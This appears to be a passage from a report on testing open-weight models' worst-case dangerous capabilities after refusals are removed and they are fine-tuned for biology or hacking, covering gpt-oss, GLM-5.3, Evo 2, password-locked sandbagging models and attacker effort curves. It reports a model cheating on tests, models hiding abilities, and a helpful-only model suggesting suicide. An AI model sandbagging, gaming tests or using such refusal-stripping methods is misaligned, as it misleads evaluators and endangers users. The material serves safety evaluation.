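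A yes-or-no score works even less well for models that give partial answers. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades helpfulness on a scale from useless to full and detailed, with partial answers in between. Such a scale can also show when a model has stopped refusing but still leaves out the important part.

Running general benchmarks before and after removing a model's refusals shows whether the removal damaged its other abilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics to check whether added safety measures make a model less able. Assessors can make the same comparison when they remove safety training. If the model has become worse at mathematics, it has probably become worse at virology too, which would make its virology score too low. The Llama trivia results are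 a good reason to include some questions that need written answers.

Assessors should also sort the remaining failures into refusals and inability. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* separates answers that comply but don't help from partial and full refusals. The paper applies these categories to harmless requests, but they would suit a dangerous-capability test just as well. An altered model that complies but fails may lack the ability, but if it still refuses, assessors need to work on it further before they can tell.

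The two kinds of failure, refusal and inability, can overlap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports claims of inability separately from refusals on grounds of harm, and counts the outputs that contain both. "I can't access that system" might be a fact or a polite refusal. If the message disappears after refusals are removed, it was probably a refusal. Wrong answers are harder to classify, because safety training could in principle make a model give a bad answer to a question it can answer well, and the transcript would look as if the model didn't know the answer.

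### Who makes the helpful-only model

A developer can go back to a version of the model from before the refusal training and finish training it without refusals. An outsider has to start with the released weights and undo the refusal training, as Anthropic had to with GLM-5.3. The developer's version should therefore be less damaged and give a better estimate of what the model can do, though the outsider's version is closer to what most attackers will have.

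Suppose the developer's helpful-only model scores 60% on a test and an outsider's version scores 50%. The ten-point gap may come from leftover refusals or from damage to the model's capabilities, and a more skilled attacker might close it. For a worst-case estimate, the developer should use the 60% score.

A developer's helpful-only version can also have side effects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that the company used for internal evaluations. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, probably as an unintended result of the helpful-only training. This isn't evidence that the model had become less capable, but the training had clearly changed more than its refusals, so assessors can't assume that a helpful-only model otherwise behaves like the original.

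Versions made outside the developer are easier for other people to check. A July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complains that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no duty to publish the results. A developer's helpful-only model also usually stays private, for good reason. But once the released model's weights are public, any competent laboratory can remove the refusals and repeat the test.

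## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm?

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and, on the same day, published a study in which Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model did better than the original on some biology tests, mainly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It was barely better at hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

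Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it advanced what models could do in these two fields. They also asked how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily others could apply the same methods after the release. They say much less about the last question, and OpenAI left estimates of the fine-tuning's cost to follow-up work.

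### One model, two training runs

The team worked on a checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b saved shortly before the model was finished. Its abilities were similar to those of the released model, whose scores appear in the model card, but the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable.

Rewarding the model for complying cut its refusals of unsafe requests to almost 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

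The biology run combined the compliance training with specialist data and practice using a web browser. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team therefore had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into existing procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no training specific to this area, because gpt-oss was far from the framework's High level and had already been trained heavily on software and research tasks. Biology was a more pressing concern than cybersecurity, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model from July 2025, as High in biology but considered every model it had evaluated well below High in cybersecurity.

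### How the biology tests work

The team used four tests of its own. Most of the questions are harmless, but they serve as proxies for skills that someone making a biological weapon would need.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix a faulty protocol, or written laboratory procedure. Each question puts a serious error into a published protocol, describes the failed result and asks what to change. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions, which are harder and more realistic. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The expert baseline is 54%. Wallace and colleagues call this the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%.

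TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, tests the same skill on protocols that a model can't have read. Scientists wrote down procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that were not online. They submitted more than 100, and OpenAI kept 52, with three questions for each. Twelve other experts with PhDs answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%.

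Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that people in the field rarely write down. OpenAI made it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published the questions. Choosing the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat. A language model grades them against detailed rubrics, and the expert baseline is roughly 20%. It was the only one of the four tests where the original gpt-oss refused a substantial share of questions.

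A model with a browser could look up some of the answers, especially on ProtocolQA, which uses published material. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain the answers and ran a classifier over the browsing transcripts to flag possible cheating. People then reviewed every flagged transcript.

### What raised the biology scores?

Wallace and colleagues present their scores as bar charts. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, transcribed the percentages below from those charts, so they may contain small errors.

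| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
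| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Subtracting each gpt-oss row from the next gives only a rough estimate of what each change added, because the last version learned compliance, browsing and biology in the same run.

Most of the improvement on Gryphon Free Response came from removing refusals, which raised the score from 0 to 62.5. Browsing and biology training then added between four and five points each. The original model had already answered nearly every question on the other three tests, so removing refusals could add little. The ProtocolQA score fell by four points, or about four questions out of 108, which could be chance or slight damage from the training.

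Browsing helped most on Tacit Knowledge, where it added 8.4 points. It added 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench.

The biology training added 0.3 points on Tacit Knowledge, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 2.6 on ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result is the most informative because the team had created training data specifically for that weakness. After all three changes, gpt-oss was 1.7 points above where it started and scored about half as high as the experts.

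The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High in biology relies heavily on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the only two tests where the modified model fell clearly short of the expert baselines. It scored more than three times the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response, and on Tacit Knowledge it beat the 80th-percentile expert, though not the consensus of experts. METR had noticed a similar pattern in o3, which beat the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so METR considered ProtocolQA especially important to that decision.

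One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

The modified gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 below it on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues write that it was one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but it is 1.2 points behind in the transcribed scores, and o3 is also ahead in OpenAI's model card. The two models are too close on that test for the order to matter much.

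The fine-tuned gpt-oss had a small lead over other open-weight models, except on TroubleshootingBench, where even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. The comparison had centred on DeepSeek R1 until the other two came out during the study and the team added them. With these models included, OpenAI found that on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It had not fine-tuned the rivals, so their worst-case scores could be higher.

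### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The virology test has 101 questions that can be answered without images. Human experts average 22% on the original version, which includes images. The pathogen test covers knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens, and the molecular biology test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that only a few experts could answer.

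These scores come from the same transcription of the charts. Perplexity Deep Research is a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. The team used it to estimate what R1 could do with a browser.

| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
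| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | no score | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

The biology training looks even less useful here. It lowered the score on three of the four tests and raised it by 0.3 points on the fourth. Averaged over all eight biology tests, browsing added 3.3 points and the biology training added 0.6. The scores alone don't show whether gpt-oss had already learned most of what this kind of training could teach it or OpenAI's training data wasn't good enough to teach it more.

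Wallace and colleagues say that on average the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with browsing (Perplexity Deep Research). On three of the tests, it did lead Perplexity Deep Research by 3.0 to 4.8 points. But it trailed by 8.4 points on the virology test, so its average lead over all four tests is one point. The average for o3 has to leave out virology because the chart has no o3 score for that test.

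In addition to question sets, SecureBio tested the modified gpt-oss on longer design tasks and tasks for AI agents, and manually tried to get dangerous help from it. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the model generally did better than an unmodified R1 but was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

### Why hacking scores hardly moved

A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking puzzle in which the player exploits a weakness in a program, website or encrypted message to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI sorts its challenges into high-school, university and professional skill levels. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, including the high-school and university sets, and kept the professional set for the final test. They used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training.

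A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole operation by exploring the network, finding weaknesses and using one to reach the next. The team used four easy ranges and one of medium difficulty, in which the model has to move between the machines behind an online shop. All five are simpler than a real company's network. The team had no human scores for comparison, but expected a security professional to solve every range and most of the puzzles.

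The model could browse the web during this training too, and people often publish solutions to capture-the-flag challenges. A model that learned to look them up would score well without getting better at hacking. To prevent this, the team had o3 search for every site with solutions or source code for the challenges, and blocked the sites it found. The team also blocked any page that contained the flag or the challenge's name, except for a few names that were common security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser.

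On the professional challenges, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the training may not have helped. The trained model scored three percentage points below o3. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

Without hints, every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges, including o3. OpenAI's documents conflict on whether any model succeeded when given hints in the form of a rough attack plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", while the model card reports that no model solved a scenario even with hints. A model that fails at the last step gets the same 0% as one that fails at the first, so these scores don't show how far each model got.

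Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, helped little in these tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a task. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's failures to a lack of general agentic ability, meaning skill at working through a long task with tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed the flag. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in agentic tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on hacking puzzles made little difference.

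OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the score. The team trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose between possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Unlimited retries would eventually help, but the team estimates that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

If the diagnosis is right, an attacker in 2025 would have gained little by training gpt-oss on more hacking puzzles of the same kind. A better scaffold might have helped more, since it can track time and remind the model what it has already tried. The diagnosis also implies that a later model could become much better at hacking just by improving at long tasks. AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks indicate that open-weight models have since made that kind of progress.

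### Did having less biology data make the model safer?

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data they had used for gpt-oss.

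gpt-oss and o4-mini score about the same on general tests of science and mathematics. If the missing biology data had made a difference, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on the biology tests, but it did about as well.

Halving the biology data seems to have provided little protection, which is discouraging for a developer hoping to make a model safer. More reassuringly, Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing the data did not lower the scores, an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting it back.

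The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion. Two separately trained models can differ in many ways besides their biology data, and one could make up for a weakness the other doesn't have. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely. A model trained on 500 descriptions of a technique instead of 1,000 can probably still describe it, while a model trained on none may not be able to. Wallace and colleagues say that further pre-training on the hazardous documents they had filtered out might raise scores by more than reinforcement learning did.

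### How close is this to the worst case?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their small training set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers have outperformed basic tools by letting an agent divide its work among several others. Many harmful abilities also depend on knowledge, and reinforcement learning may not teach a model much that it doesn't already know.

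All of these weaknesses would make the estimate too low, so the study shows that gpt-oss could do at least this much after fine-tuning. In the model card, OpenAI accordingly describes its hacking scores as probable "lower bounds on model capability".

The comparisons with other models are also uncertain. Some scores have margins of error several points wide, and the ranking changes from test to test. Wallace and colleagues add that one model might be more useful to an attacker than another for reasons the test scores don't reflect, such as being easier to fine-tune or making up fewer facts.

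The team later presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference abstract reports the same experiments and findings as the August 2025 version but ends differently. Wallace and colleagues concluded the earlier abstract by saying that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the new one, they write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Because this claim is about harm rather than a company's decision, it depends more directly on the comparisons with other models.

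### What METR was allowed to review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to examine its method. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

METR could recommend ways to draw out more dangerous ability, or additional tests, but OpenAI would consider these recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk and it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It began with a draft and transcripts describing malicious fine-tuning of a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

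METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions but did make one material edit. It removed a passage that mentioned differences between an earlier draft and the published study in how OpenAI had handled a request for clearer danger thresholds. OpenAI asked for the removal because it considers its drafts confidential.

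METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed an earlier version that had made scores too high, and retested all the models |
| Fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing power at test time | Published plots, which METR credits for one test |
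| State what computing power, skill and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described its assumed attacker |
| Report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and separate refusals from inability | Published separate scores for the model with only its refusals removed |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for High, and explain why ProtocolQA is included | Explained ProtocolQA's role but did not publish the criteria |

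METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed, which is generous in places. For example, METR had asked for failures to be sorted into refusals and inability. A separate score for the model without refusals shows how much refusing had lowered the original score, but it doesn't sort the remaining failures this way.

METR and OpenAI also seem to disagree about how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The ninth could be the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented.

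The number could also come from OpenAI's model card, which doesn't give a separate total for METR. In it, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. METR may have mistaken this nine for a count of its own recommendations. The totals still wouldn't match, because if METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent, the other reviewers made only five, and at most 11 could be urgent. OpenAI may have split or relabelled some of them.

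The missing criteria for High matter more than the count. OpenAI first answered that it decides holistically whether a model reaches High. When METR raised the subject again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

Outsiders can therefore see that the modified gpt-oss scored about 28% on ProtocolQA, against an expert baseline of 54%. They can't tell whether a score of 55% would have made the model High, or whether it would also have had to beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests developers could update the thresholds regularly, as long as they show them to the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

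## When does training in a dangerous field add real ability?

OpenAI's biology training raised gpt-oss's scores by only 0.6 points on average. A year later, about a month of further training helped the Chinese company Z.ai more than double its GLM model's score on a test of software exploitation. Both companies trained a capable model on tasks from a dangerous field, so assessors need a way to predict which result such training will produce.

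### Three effects of domain training

Domain training can bring out knowledge that a model already has but doesn't use when asked. It can teach procedure, such as how to use a debugger or recover from a mistake halfway through a long task. It can also add facts that the model hadn't learned.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, an assessor can ask a model to translate French words like a professional translator, but can't give it a French–English dictionary. Deliberately providing the dictionary can still help diagnose what the model lacks. If it translates well only with the dictionary, it knows how to translate but lacks the vocabulary.

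| Effect | Training that suits it | What an assessor would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out existing knowledge | Supervised fine-tuning on a few correct examples | A jump after very little training, even on topics the examples don't cover |
| Teaching procedure and tool use | Reinforcement learning on many varied tasks that a program can check | A gradual rise, largest on long tasks, with fewer mistakes in using tools |
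| Adding knowledge | Further training on a large body of material from the field | A rise mainly on topics in the material; before training, the model does well if the prompt contains the facts |

Ten examples can't teach a textbook's worth of virology, so if ten examples raise a virology score by 30 points, the model must have known most of the material already. A slow rise is harder to interpret, because the model might still have had the knowledge but in a form that was difficult to reach. One training run can also have all three effects, and separating them properly takes several more runs.

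### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

Greenblatt and colleagues tested when fine-tuning misses an ability that a model already has. They trained capable models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried different methods of recovering the hidden ability without the password. They compared the resulting scores with the score the password gave to measure how much each method had missed.

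The experiments tested models with about seven billion weights on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. When the model had to write a long answer, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives the model less to learn from than a full worked answer.

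With good examples, supervised fine-tuning came close to the score with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. The model had learned that hidden skill through reinforcement learning, which probably worked better than copying the reference answers.

Poor training examples limited how much ability fine-tuning recovered, however many the team used. When a weaker Llama model wrote the examples, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise in biology if a model knew more than the experts who wrote its training examples.

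The team also tried reinforcement learning without any examples, rewarding correct answers. This recovered most of the programming and code-explanation ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that produced few correct solutions to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text.

Taylor, Black and colleagues ran similar experiments on a Llama model with 70 billion weights in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Training on one correct example from the test task restored full performance in every locked model. Training against refusals didn't work, nor did training on examples from tasks where the models weren't underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, while examples from subjects outside the lock did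 little.

This complicates worst-case testing because assessors prefer to train on harmless material. If a model underperformed only on dangerous questions, removing its refusals and training it on ordinary biology might leave the dangerous ability hidden. The experiments don't show that any released model behaves this way, since the researchers installed the locks themselves. But they are a reason to include at least a few training examples that closely resemble the real test.

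A jump in score after one example doesn't prove that a model had hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that a single example sometimes raised the scores of models without a lock. Those models may simply have learned what sort of answer the test required. This hardly matters for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker could get the same improvement.

Password locks may also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes newer test models built to withstand further training, because unlocking a model may only show that its lock was weak.

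*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal signals while it ran, without altering its weights, elicited hidden capabilities as well as fine-tuning did on eleven password-locked models. The method failed on models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that reroutes those signals.

Before concluding that a new open-weight model lacks an ability, assessors could use a locked model as a control by hiding a harmless ability in a copy of the new model and checking that their training method recovers it. If the method failed this check, not finding an ability in the new model would be poor evidence that the ability was missing. Passing would show only that the method can bring out existing knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their experiments may be a poor guide to what an attacker could add with tools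 or further fine-tuning.

### What a month of training added to GLM

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company says that both models use the same base model and that all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 comes from post-training (all training after pre-training).

| Test | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
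| CyberGym | Percentage of 1,507 known software flaws triggered | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Average percentage of the way to a full exploit, over 41 flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploitation tasks solved, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Exploitation tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Percentage of general command-line tasks solved | 4.6 | 28.3 |

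All the scores are Z.ai's own, and Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* relays a Reuters warning that nobody had independently verified them at launch. The card describes the cybersecurity test set-up for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so different set-ups could account for part of the gain. Outside testers have since found GLM-5.3 highly capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete exploits on its own, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which it broke the rules.

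The scores also need careful interpretation because the tests measure different things. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian consultancy noze, explains that a model passes a CyberGym task by crashing a program through a known flaw. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw or do anything useful with it.

ExploitBench gives credit for each step from a crash towards control of the program, so a score of 54.4 doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 fully exploited 54% of the flaws. Models also sometimes earn credit through a flaw other than the intended one. This makes the test less precise, though either flaw could be useful to an attacker.

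The gain on CyberGym looks small partly because GLM-5.2 had little room left to improve. GLM-5.3 failed about a third fewer tasks. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 in the same time. Giving GLM-5.2 six hours instead of two added only ten tasks, so the training helped far more than the extra time.

Z.ai deliberately had its model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company calls the new cyber ability "emergent", but it was only partly a by-product of training for other things. Xataka describes Z.ai as surprised by how far the ability grew as the company scaled up the training.

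The large rise on Terminal Bench, which isn't a hacking test, suggests that GLM-5.3 also became much better at long computer tasks in general. That would fit OpenAI's diagnosis that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks. But Z.ai changed the general training and the cyber training together. To separate their effects, someone would have to repeat the training without the cyber tasks and compare the two models.

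### Could an attacker have done the same?

The GLM comparison suggests that a developer can achieve large gains but an attacker cannot. Xataka reports that over a month Z.ai added training environments, varied the tasks and used more computing power. Each environment is a simulated computer system with a task and an automatic check for success. Building enough of them takes skilled engineers, and Z.ai already had those engineers and the software for training a very large model.

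It is less clear how much computing power the training took, because the model card gives no figure. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the uncompressed file at 1,508 GB. Holding that in memory would take at least nineteen 80 GB processors, and training takes more memory than running. That rules out hobbyists, but not the attacker OpenAI imagined. At $2 per processor-hour, $1 million would rent nearly 700 processors for a month. We don't know whether Z.ai used more or fewer than that, so we can't conclude that the training would be too expensive for a well-funded attacker. Expertise and training environments seem more likely to be the obstacle.

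Attackers didn't have to do the training themselves. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so anyone with the hardware could download a more dangerous version of GLM-5.2. This is close to the case of the honest biology start-up, except that the original developer did the training. A careful worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June, using an attacker's budget, could have been accurate about what attackers could do themselves and still been out of date by September.

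### Teaching a DNA model about missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that works with DNA sequences. To limit misuse, its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version with seven billion weights on public virus sequences to see how much ability this restored. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes their set of tests, called BioRiskEval.

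They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. They trained Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus (a group of closely related species), then tested it on the missing species. In both genera they tried, perplexity fell to about the level for harmless DNA from Evo 2's original training. This took 0.72 processor-hours, which costs less than $2 at the rate used above.

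Leaving out a whole genus made the task much harder. In one virus family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the harmless level. In the other family, it didn't fall significantly, even after much longer training. The gain depended on how closely the test material resembled the training material, as expected if Evo 2 was learning something new. Leaving out one species therefore gives a developer little protection if its close relatives are in public databases.

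A model that predicts a virus's sequence well can still be poor at predicting what a mutation would do, so Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could rank mutations by their measured effects. They scored it by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Fine-tuning for 28.9 processor-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That closed most of the gap with ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered these viruses out of its training data.

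Wei and colleagues then tried to find out whether fine-tuning had added this knowledge or brought out knowledge the model already had. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's internal signals. A probe of Evo 2 before fine-tuning scored 0.159 on nearly the same mutations, and fine-tuning the model barely improved the probe's score. They conclude that Evo 2 had already picked up relevant knowledge despite the filtering.

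This is probably right, but the scores overstate it. The team fitted the probe using 5,600 measured mutations, so the probe itself had learned something about viruses. They also probed a Llama text model that had no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's score at about 0.10. Llama therefore reached roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score, and only the remaining third is good evidence of knowledge in Evo 2.

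A probe for virulence, using influenza data from mice, gave a similar result. The best correlation was 0.46 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on influenza sequences improved it by only about 5%.

Wei and colleagues describe the correlations for mutations as modest and say that their findings don't directly indicate a real-world threat. The study shows that an attacker with few resources could undo much of the filtering's effect on these tests, but the recovered ability would be weak.

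The result may not carry over to language models with broader gaps in their training. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out an entire scientific field has a more lasting effect than filtering out a niche topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried.

### Where to expect a large gain

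Domain training gets the most useful feedback when a program can check the answers. A program can test whether an exploit works and repeat the test thousands of times, but someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure to check it properly. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a checkable task by planting errors in procedures, but finding a planted error is only part of what a scientist does when an experiment fails.

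Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works only if the model sometimes succeeds at them. gpt-oss scored 0% on every simulated network without hints, so training on those networks would have had almost nothing to reward. GLM-5.2 could already solve a few dozen exploitation tasks. The same training budget may therefore add much more ability to a newer model, and a disappointing result from 2025 is a poor guide to what similar training would do now.

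The gain from further training also depends on how much training the developer has already done. If gpt-oss's earlier training limited its gains, as Wallace and colleagues expected, a model released with little post-training should leave an attacker more to gain. But even an extensively trained model may still improve with more training, or more varied training. GLM-5.2 was already a strong coding model, and its successor still improved a great deal.

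Likewise, an attacker would gain most from tool training if the developer had neglected it. Browsing helped gpt-oss more than biology training did, but assessors should expect a smaller gain from tool training where a model already uses the right tools well.

Fine-tuning can restore some ability within hours if the relevant material was scarce in the model's original training but is easy to find elsewhere, as with the virus sequences missing from Evo 2. But if the material is scarce everywhere, as with laboratory know-how that scientists rarely write down, the attacker has to produce it, and so does the assessor.

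## How does capability grow with the attacker's compute, data and attempts?

Z.ai produced a much better hacking model with about a month of further training, but its results don't show what a week or a year would have achieved. An assessor would need an attacker effort curve, which plots the capability an attacker obtains against the computing power, training examples, expert hours or attempts the attacker uses. A test at one budget gives a single point on the curve. If a model scores 30% after $10,000 of work, that result doesn't show whether it would score 31% or 60% after $100,000.

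Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly, and the effect soon levels off. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, the first ten examples produced most of the effect, and going from fifty to a hundred made no difference. A developer can try to make refusals harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can therefore increase the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs, but it can't limit how much of the refusal behaviour the attacker eventually removes. Skills usually improve more slowly, and it is much harder to tell where they level off.

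### What $36 of computing adds

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with eight H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, and no help from a stronger model or an outside expert. They tested a 32-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen 2.5 on 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a high-school competition. With an existing scaffold and one attempt at each challenge, the model solved 58%.

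The team tried five ways of spending the budget:

- Start each challenge again from scratch, up to 33 times.
- Let each attempt run for more rounds of commands and results.
- Have the model write itself new advice after each failure, then try again, up to 15 times.
- Fine-tune the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at a separate set of practice challenges.
- Have the model redesign its own scaffold, using the practice challenges to compare designs.

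The best result was more than 40% above the starting score, or about 29 challenges solved instead of 21. Writing new advice helped most. Part of the gain came from having more tries, since the starting score allowed only one. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can keep trying, but it doesn't mean that the model became 40% more skilled.

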